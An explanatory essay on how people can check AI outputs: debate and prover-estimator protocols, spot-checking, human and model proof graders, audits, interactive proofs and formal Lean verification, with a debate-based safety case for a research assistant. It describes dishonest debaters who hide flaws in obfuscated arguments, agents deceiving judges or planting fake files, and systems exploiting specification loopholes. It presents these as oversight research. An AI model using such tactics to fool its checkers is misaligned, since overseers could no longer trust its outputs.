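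A majority vote on each passage protects against occasional human mistakes, which are spread across passages, but not against a dishonest prover who concentrates false answers on one passage. With five readers for each passage, there are 50,000 answers. To hide one bad passage, the prover has to falsify three of that passage's five answers, or 0.006% of the total. The verifier must repeat about 31,600 questions to find at least one of the three with 95% probability, compared with 9,500 when each passage had one reader.

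Redundancy works better when the whole task is a single question. If 801 of 1,001 people answer "yes", a prover must falsify 301 answers, about 30%, to reverse the majority. But with a majority that large, the verifier could simply poll a random sample of the people. If the vote is 511 to 490, changing 11 answers, or about 1%, is enough. Robustness therefore depends on the input as well as the program. In the MNIST experiment, the researchers could calculate robustness because they had all the answers, but a verifier who asks only 80 questions usually has to assume it.

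A developer can sometimes choose a question that tolerates errors, such as "Are fewer than 5% of the passages unclear?" The verifier can then check a sample of passages, provided it only needs to distinguish contracts with no unclear passages from those with at least 5%. This gap resembles the one in the PCP theorem, but it comes from weakening the question. The weaker question is not enough for a buyer who would lose millions over one unclear clause.

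Human inconsistency causes a separate problem. Suppose a judge who sees the same question again gives a different answer 5% of the time. An honest prover who recorded the original answers would then have only about a 5% chance of passing all 59 checks. The verifier would have to allow some mismatches and take more samples. Even then, it could recognize a dishonest prover only if the judge's rate of inconsistency were well below ε. Asking several people each time might reduce the inconsistency, but would multiply the number of human answers needed.

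None of these methods corrects a mistake that the judge makes consistently. If an AI system words an unfair clause so that nearly every reader considers it fair, the oracle's answer is "yes", and a verifier who samples that clause will confirm that answer.

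## Spot-checking arguments written in ordinary language

People can judge the clarity of a contract one passage at a time, but the steps of an argument depend on each other. Suppose a reader checks 20 random steps of a 1,000-step argument and finds nothing wrong. If 14% of the steps were visibly wrong, the sample would have had a 95% chance of including one, so the reader has evidence that fewer are. But as with any ordinary proof, a single bad step would probably escape the check, and the conclusion may depend on it.

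A PCP has three properties that prose lacks:

- **Fixed symbols and rules.** Each position holds a bit, and the verifier's program settles whether a combination of bits passes. Two readers of a sentence can disagree about what it means as well as whether it is true.
- **Local checks that together imply the claim.** If a string passes every check the verifier might make, the claim is true. A prose argument can have a false conclusion even though each step looks right by itself.
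- **An encoding that spreads errors.** Every string offered for a false claim fails at least half of the checks. In prose, a mistake can stay in one sentence.

An ordinary formal proof has the first two properties but not the third, so checking only a sample of its lines is unreliable, though checking every line works. For an argument in prose, even checking every step separately may not be enough.

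### A word that changes its meaning

Here is an invented argument for prescribing a drug:

1. A trial gave a new drug to 10,000 patients with high blood pressure and a placebo to 10,000 others.
2. Blood pressure fell significantly more in the patients who took the drug.
3. The researchers had assigned patients to the two groups at random.
4. The groups therefore differed systematically only in whether they took the drug.
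5. The drug therefore caused the significant fall.
6. The hospital's patients resemble those in the trial.
7. The drug would therefore cause a significant fall in the hospital's patients.
8. The drug is cheap and has no serious side effects.
9. A significant fall in blood pressure prevents many strokes.
10. The hospital should therefore prescribe the drug, which would prevent many strokes cheaply and safely.

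In step 2, "significantly" has its statistical meaning, that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, while in step 9 "significant" has its everyday meaning of "large". A trial of this size can detect a difference of half a millimetre of mercury, but so small a fall would prevent few strokes. Each step is reasonable when read naturally, and step 10 seems to follow from steps 7, 8 and 9, so a reader who checks the ten steps one at a time may approve them all.

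To find the flaw, the reader has to compare what the word means in steps 2 and 9. A random sample of five steps includes both only 22% of the time. If a 1,000-step argument contained one such shift in meaning, a random sample of 20 steps would include both relevant steps about once in 2,600 attempts.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran into this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. Their remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the opponent asks whether "significantly" in step 2 means "by a large amount", the copy can say yes, which makes step 2 false, or no, which exposes the gap before step 10. Verifiers that question separated provers catch inconsistent answers in a similar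 way.

### Obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination doesn't help if neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano found that on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters knew that something in the argument was wrong, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits, provides an example. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and gives two reasons: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X except itself. At least one of these reasons is false, but a debater who could always tell which of them were false could factor the number by checking the reasons for different values of X.

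A judge might distrust this argument because it looks so unlike an honest one. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this many times. Some of the assumptions will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

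Honest arguments can be just as long as obfuscated ones. In the examples from the physics debates, honest arguments had around 30 claims when the debaters had written out less than half of each argument, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. A judge who checks one step of an obfuscated argument will almost always find it correct, as they would with an honest argument.

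Barnes and Christiano conclude that random checking works only if an argument is short enough for the checkers to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind. If each debater had to write out the full argument, the other could search it for flaws, but only if the argument is short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that people can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

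### What prover-estimator debate assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the critic no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue through d levels until they reach a question for a human judge. Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she gets their direction right, and she gains little from small errors.

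Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims at the next level, his estimate is off by about one point. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

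The guarantee that an honest Alice can win requires that the AI playing her can answer every subquestion correctly and that the breakdown is stable. Stability means that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all q of its steps, ρ equals q, because an error in one randomly chosen step makes each step wrong with probability 1/q but always overturns the conclusion.

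An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With five levels (d = 5), this minimum is about 1/4,000 when ρ is 4 and 1/1,000,000 when ρ is 10. The guarantee is therefore weak for long chains of necessary steps, which are common in mathematics and law.

Bob is protected against a dishonest Alice even without stability, but only on average over a distribution of questions, whereas the soundness of a PCP covers each false claim. If no stable breakdown exists, the protocol rejects Alice's argument even when it is correct. The bound on Bob's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q), about a billion when q is 10, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at each level. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error.

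Debate is meant as a training method, so mistakes by the human judge matter too. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) constructed learning problems in which the learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but can be forced to make on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. If d is 100, ten wrong verdicts can lead to about a thousand mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

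### How well models and people find errors

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can check individual steps. Three models wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from mathematical olympiads and similar competitions, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. This took over 500 hours, or more than 16 minutes a step. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one, as 42% did. This standard means that one error can make many steps count as wrong, but only a reader who has followed the solution from the beginning can apply the standard.

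The researchers then tested 29 models as checkers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on correct and incorrect items.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each step | 86.5% | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Judge the whole solution | 89.7% | 85.7% | 78.2% |
| Find the first wrong step | 70.6% | 52.5% | 53.5% |

All three models were better at detecting that a solution was wrong than at locating its first error, which *FaithSieve* (2026) defines as the earliest step that makes the proof mathematically unreliable. Weak checkers approved almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of correct solutions and located only about 1% of first errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

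Expert graders don't always agree with each other. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts gave the same grade to 32.3% of 65 undergraduate answers.

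Graders may disagree because one of them missed an error or because they differ on how serious it is. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that missed errors often explained disagreements between human teaching assistants. The model in that study usually noticed the mistakes but graded them more harshly than the humans did. On a late part of a problem that depended on earlier parts, human graders agreed with each other 93% of the time and with the model 33% of the time.

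Combining several models does not remove the uncertainty. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a proof passed only if three model judges all approved it. This rule disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs, passing 45 that the human failed and failing 76 that the human passed. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed 40 of the disputed proofs without knowing who had given which verdict, and agreed with the human on 22. Many of the disputed passes also reflected the grading scale, since the human had given 32 of the 45 a middling grade of 4 or 5, which the judges could not give.

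Fluent writing can also hide errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared seven graders with experts on university-level proofs, and one of the graders often approved flawed arguments because they read coherently. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) checked every step of 21 research-level proofs. Some flawed proofs still passed because they presented false mathematics in an unfamiliar field in a rigorous style. The checker also failed to verify three valid proofs because it lacked information about properties that specialists take for granted. In *GTBench* (2026), a model judge's disagreements with human experts on graph theory suggest that it has trouble with subtle errors of definition in long proofs, and the shift in the meaning of "significant" is an error of this kind.

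Saunders and colleagues came closest to spot-checking in a 2020 experiment that showed each judge only one step of an argument (described in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that biased its answer, and work from 2024 showing that a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its answer. This matters a great deal to someone who reads the reasoning to learn why a model recommended a plan, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, since a valid proof establishes the theorem however the model found it. Even an honest system may have to give a different argument from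 the one it used. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert's intuition may have no short explanation that a layperson can check.

### What random audits can establish

An auditor can estimate how often a system makes mistakes by checking a random sample of its outputs. If 40 out of 400 are wrong, the error rate on outputs of that kind is probably between 7% and 13%. Estimating the rate of rare errors requires a larger sample, and the auditor must be able to recognize a wrong output.

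An auditor who samples single steps can estimate the share of steps that are wrong, but not the share of arguments that contain an error. Suppose that 1% of all steps are wrong and every argument has 50 steps. If the errors are independent, about 60% of the arguments contain none. If they all fall in 2% of the arguments, with half the steps wrong in each, 98% of the arguments contain none.

Knowing the error rate may be enough for a user if no single mistake does much harm. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline how a developer could argue that an AI research assistant is safe even though it sometimes gives wrong answers. The assistant would work in an isolated data centre, and the developer would reset it about every 12 hours. Under these conditions, few of its errors could cause serious harm, and continued training would keep errors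 rare. The sketch also assumes that the model explores its options fully during training, that human judgements are mostly reliable, and that debate avoids obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind.

Audits can also deter deliberate cheating. If an auditor checks 5% of outputs, cheating is a losing strategy once the penalty for being caught exceeds 19 times the gain from escaping. This works only if the system responds to the penalty and the auditor recognizes the cheating, which is hard when the argument is obfuscated. The penalty also doesn't prevent unintentional errors.

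### Deliberation as an interactive proof

A structured conversation can give a stronger guarantee than an audit, because it can limit the chance that a particular false claim is accepted. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who questions a language model about a claim and checks the details it supplies. Their guarantee against false claims has three conditions:

- The claim stays fixed during the review and is definitely true or false.
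- When the reviewer carries out a check correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most q, whatever the model answers.
- The reviewer carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever has happened so far and however confusingly the model presents its answers.

The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)) after each passed check. The reviewer rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ. The reviewer then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to the conversation. Questions that only clarify a point don't change the score.

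For example, a conference organizer wants to confirm that a schedule has no conflicts, which means meeting 100 requirements. The organizer repeatedly picks one at random and checks it. If only one is violated, a correct check misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. With c = 0.9 and δ = 5%, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a violation at most 1% of the time.

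Longer reviews also make it harder for true claims to pass, because one mistake by the reviewer can end in rejection. The guarantee for true claims also requires that the model answer adequately with a known probability and that the reviewer have time for enough checks. In the schedule example, even if the model always answers adequately, the theorem guarantees a true claim only a 0.9³³² chance of acceptance, which is less than one in a quadrillion. The actual chance may be higher.

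The method works much better when each check covers more of the claim. To test whether AB = C for matrices A, B and C, the reviewer can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If even one entry of C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, because multiplying by x combines many entries, as the Hadamard verifier does when it adds up random equations. With the reliability figures Zhang and colleagues assume, five such checks accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time.

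Their theorems take q and c as given, and they offer no way to work out these values for a free conversation. They also have not tested the method with people. In simulations where Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions, answers that Haiku accepted without revision were 93.5% accurate, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers, Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them. But on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's initially wrong answers without revision and only 25% of the right ones. Haiku was not following the prescribed checks, so the results are evidence about questioning by a model in general, not about the theorems.

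### Could prose have a checkable format?

None of these results proves that a checkable prose format is impossible. Barnes and Christiano report finding no way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones, but one may exist. The oracle theorems in the previous section don't settle the question either, because they concern methods that must also work for random answers. An impossibility theorem for prose would need a precise definition of a correct prose argument.

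*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tries to make prose proofs easier to check by rewriting them as modules that a model checks separately. Each check is more local, but the model still checks every module, and an error can be confined to one of them. A prose counterpart of a PCP would need an encoding in which every argument for a false conclusion has visible faults in a constant fraction of its parts. Nobody has found such an encoding that works directly on prose, and the known constructions require translating the argument into a formal language first.

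## Asking AI systems for outputs that can be checked formally

If people can check an argument reliably only after someone translates it into a formal language, a developer could require an AI system to produce formal output from the start. The system would give a proof with each answer, and a simple program could check that proof, so a user could rely on the answer without trusting the system or following its reasoning.

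### The proposal for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) take this idea furthest in *Provably safe systems*, proposing that powerful AI systems run only software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. They call this the only path that guarantees control. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, so a proof of safety is equally trustworthy whether it comes from a hostile or a friendly system.

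Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached. Hardware makers would build chips that run only such code. The deployed programs would generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings the two researchers consider too messy to verify. People would still write the specifications, with help from AI.

They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and spread a deadly virus. The design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it is safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones would run without a proof.

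Such a proof needs a formal definition of "safe for humans" and a mathematical model of the human body accurate enough to apply it. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs establish facts about symbols, and that these facts tell us about the world only as far as the models behind them are accurate. He argued that nobody has good enough models or measurements for threats such as engineered viruses.

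Tegmark and Omohundro write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a system that meets this specification can still let in an intruder who talked an employee into revealing a password, because that intruder has valid credentials.

In 2023 they expected AI to take over finding formal proofs, and cited a system that had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a mathematical library. This part of their forecast has held up well. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, and the company's model had written a formal proof of each. Finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computation at the company's prices. However, these proofs are about mathematics, where people had already agreed on what needed proving.

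### How a proof assistant checks every step

Some answers need no separate proof. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, about functions built from additions and multiplications. It claimed that if a certain determinant computed from such a function is a nonzero constant, no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, as CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek* (2026) reports. It turns the numbers x, y and z into

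(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can confirm this with pencil and paper, regardless of how the model found the formula.

Most theorems have no such short certificate, so they need a proof. In a formal proof, each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If line 12 is "P" and line 15 is "P implies Q", then line 16 can be "Q". A checker only has to compare symbols, whatever P and Q mean.

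A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs with a small trusted core, called the kernel. The rest of the system can be large and unreliable because the kernel checks whatever it produces. It may include search programs, shortcuts for routine steps and an AI model that guesses. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for another system, Metamath, that is 300 lines of Python and takes time proportional to the length of the proof. Since such programs are short, several people can write their own and compare the results. When Anthropic published a proof of a 1979 conjecture of Leslie Valiant's in November 2026, three independently written checkers accepted the Lean version, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

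### When a PCP would still help

A PCP usually adds little to this kind of checking. Someone must write the formal proof before converting it into a PCP, and once it exists, a computer can read all of it. At a million steps a second, checking a proof of 100 million steps takes 100 seconds. The kernel also rejects any proof with a bad step, even if the theorem is true, which a PCP verifier need not do.

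Succinct arguments become more useful when the proof is enormous and the claim is short. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed by computer that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, then three numbers of the same colour must satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes, which would take more than 18 days to download at a gigabit per second. A succinct argument built from a PCP or an IOP could be small enough to send in seconds. But someone would first have to run a prover on a computation of that size, and the provers described earlier are hundreds of times slower than the computations they prove.

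A PCP-based argument also suits a verifier with very little computing power or a poor connection. The chips that Tegmark and Omohundro want to put in drones and laboratory machines might be verifiers of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro list zero-knowledge proofs among the things such hardware could check. These proofs reveal only that a claim is true, so they also help when the prover wants to keep the underlying proof secret.

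### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum studied how to train a model to prove that its answers are correct. They call a model self-proving if, for most inputs of the kind it will receive, it gives a correct answer and convinces a verifier of it. The verifier's soundness, however, must hold for every input.

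Their experiment used the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model outputs the answer, 53, and two multipliers, 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The equation implies that any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides 53, so no common divisor can be larger.

A small language model trained only on questions and answers was right almost every time but gave no proofs. The researchers tried three ways of teaching it to prove its answers:

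- **Transcript learning.** The model imitates examples of proofs that the verifier accepts. It then proved about 60% of its answers.
- **Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.** The model generates its own attempts after transcript learning and trains on those that the verifier accepts. This raised the rate to about 78%.
- **Annotated transcripts.** The examples also include the intermediate steps of the usual algorithm. This gave the best rate, about 96%.

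When such a model fails, the user knows that its answer is unproven. But all three methods need a verifier before training starts, so somebody must already have defined what counts as a correct answer. Learning from feedback also requires a model that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise it has no accepted attempts to learn from.

### The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which some of the hardness results above assume, is a test of how much a formal proof can settle. According to Enter.co, an OpenAI model found a refutation of ETH on 16 October 2026, and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and published the paper and the Lean files. Anthropic announced its own refutation the same day.

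Root.cz reports that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. That bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), under which at least 2^(δn) steps are needed for some fixed δ above zero. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/f(n)) steps contradicts ETH if f(n) grows without limit, however slowly. Dias and Lima explain that OpenAI's paper contains two such bounds. An appendix proves the stronger one, and the main text develops a different algorithm whose exponent is larger by a factor of log log n. Anyone who wants to use a bound stronger than the one in Lean has to rely on the prose proof.

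Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, organized an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted it. They wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, and they asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. Asianet Newsable reports that the reviewers are unpaid and may publish whatever they conclude. A day earlier, a panel of mathematicians had advised companies not to choose reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers access before others.

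Papers from November don't report an outcome of this review, and they treat the result differently. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, write that the hypothesis is false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still describes both refutations as claims. Dias and Lima accept OpenAI's proofs without assessing them.

The Lean check provides strong evidence that each step follows from the one before, so reviewers do not need to search a sixty-page proof for a faulty inference. They still have to read the formal statement, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. Here, the statement must define what an algorithm is and what counts as one step. A machine that could multiply and divide whole numbers of any length in a single step could solve 3SAT in polynomially many steps. Lean's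 kernel could accept the proof of a theorem about such a machine even if the theorem had no bearing on ETH, which is about ordinary computers.

People must also judge whether the algorithm has any practical use. Dias and Lima worked out the constants that OpenAI's paper leaves unstated. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that, for 3SAT in general, no algorithm of the type it studies gains anything below about 2^6000 variables. These limits concern what the proofs guarantee, and later algorithms may do better.

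Researchers also had to work out what the result means for other theorems. Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But Brunner and colleagues showed that many results based on ETH still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990.

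Finally, people want to understand the proof. Impagliazzo told AFP (*L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA*) that he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain the reasoning. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem that OpenAI has since proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that OpenAI's proof is correct because it reportedly has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) is a rewrite of another OpenAI proof for human readers, written partly so that its author could understand the proof.

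### A valid proof of the wrong statement

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a formal certificate moves trust from the model to the Lean kernel, but someone still has to decide whether the formal statement is the one that matters. This is part of the specification problem, the difficulty of stating formally what an output should satisfy. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions three replies that experts would like to be able to give people who claim to have solved an open problem: the file doesn't compile, it changes the theorem's statement, or it assumes extra axioms. A program can detect extra axioms, but it can detect a changed statement only if it has a correct one to compare it with.

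Small conventions can change what a statement means. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The formula (n − 1) + 1 = n looks true but is false there when n is 0. Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such numbers.

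The formal theorem may also cover only part of the written claim. In October 2026, Xie examined 38 groups of results from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. He recorded a Lean proof of the main result for 19 of them, two after only a partial inspection. For another five, he recorded a Lean proof of only a companion result. One manuscript claims to prove the Mahler conjecture, a problem in geometry, in both its symmetric and general forms, but Xie lists a Lean proof only for the symmetric form.

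A different mismatch appeared in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said formalizing and verifying the proof took 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean version is enough to show that it is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked that step.

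The risk is smaller when other people wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof, because comparing a proof's final statement with an existing definition is much easier than judging a new one that the prover supplied. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean and Mathlib communities have verified the proof.

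### How often translations go wrong

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical language into a formal language. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh measured its errors using a standard set of competition problems, each stated in both English and Lean. The two statements did not match exactly for more than half of the problems, even though researchers had used the set for years to compare AI systems.

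They also tested the complete process, in which a system reads the English problem, translates it into a formal statement and proves that statement. A solution counted only if the formal proof matched the original problem. Published systems had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proving. If these rates had applied independently, about 67% of problems would have passed both stages, but only about 36% did. After the researchers corrected the problem statements, the best result rose to 70%.

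Specifications for programs have a similar problem. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too weak nor too strong for only about half of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but training a system to satisfy a checker also rewards it for finding whatever loopholes remain.

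### Turning everyday instructions into rules

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, apply formal checking to AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. Their system judges a record of what the agent did in four phases:

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions.
2. A program reads prices, dates and similar facts directly from the record, and the language model answers the remaining questions.
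3. The system writes rules that combine these facts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.
4. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether all the rules hold.

In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and says that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel stay starts a day early, so the solver rejects the bookings.

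The example also contains a translation error. The formal rule requires the hotel booking to start on or after the arrival date, while the user asked for the same date. A booking from 18 March would satisfy the rule but leave the user without a room for two nights. The solver would have proved that the booking met the formal rule, even though it didn't meet the user's request.

Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.6% across three benchmarks over language models that judge the record directly. A 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy. When agents received feedback from the formal checks, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from ordinary model judges did not improve it.

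These figures measure agreement with AI models, not with people. Three leading models each judged every record three times, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer. If all three make the same kind of error, a judge that also makes it scores well. The solver also depends on the facts the language model extracts. If a verdict needs 20 such facts and the model gets each right 99% of the time, independently, all 20 are right only 82% of the time.

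Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent's explanations cannot sway the solver, because its input includes only facts drawn from the agent's actions and observations. This is an advantage over a judge that reads a persuasive account. But an agent that creates a fake file may still mislead the model that extracts the facts.

### Mathematics, software, law and advice

How much a formal proof is worth depends on how much of the task people can specify.

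| Field | What a specification can cover | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Nearly any theorem | Whether the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Software | Required outputs, access rules, freedom from certain errors | Whether the specification is complete, and whether users and hardware behave as assumed |
| Legal compliance | Rules with fixed definitions and limits | The facts of the case and the meaning of vague terms |
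| Open-ended advice | Calculations and fixed limits | Goals, priorities and uncertain predictions |

Specialists can usually find a mistaken definition in mathematics because they largely agree on what the terms mean. But people who commission software often discover what they want only after using it. A proof that the program meets its specification then guarantees only that it does what they originally asked for, which may differ from what they now want.

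In law, an authority can decide which specification counts. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026), Avni, Dolev and colleagues propose that regulators publish formal rules and that an AI system attach to each output a proof that it complies with them. Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rules, the output and the proof, so that an auditor can later confirm what the user relied on and when. Avni and colleagues built versions for tax calculations, self-driving vehicles and recommendations.

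Formal checks don't cover free prose, whether the inputs are authentic, or whether the rules themselves are correct. Suppose a taxpayer earns 60,000, deducts 10,000 in expenses and pays 20% on the rest. A system can prove that the tax is 10,000. If the taxpayer invented the expenses, the proof is still valid, and a signature on the false receipt shows only who signed it. If a rule allows "reasonable" expenses, an official or a court must decide what is reasonable before the calculation can begin.

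No formal check can settle whether advice is good. Suppose someone asks an AI system which of two jobs to take. The system can use the person's figures to prove that one job leaves 8% more money after tax and rent. It cannot prove that the work will be interesting or that the manager will be fair, and two sensible people with the same offers might choose differently. A system that could give only proven statements would have to leave out these considerations, which may matter more to the person than the extra money.
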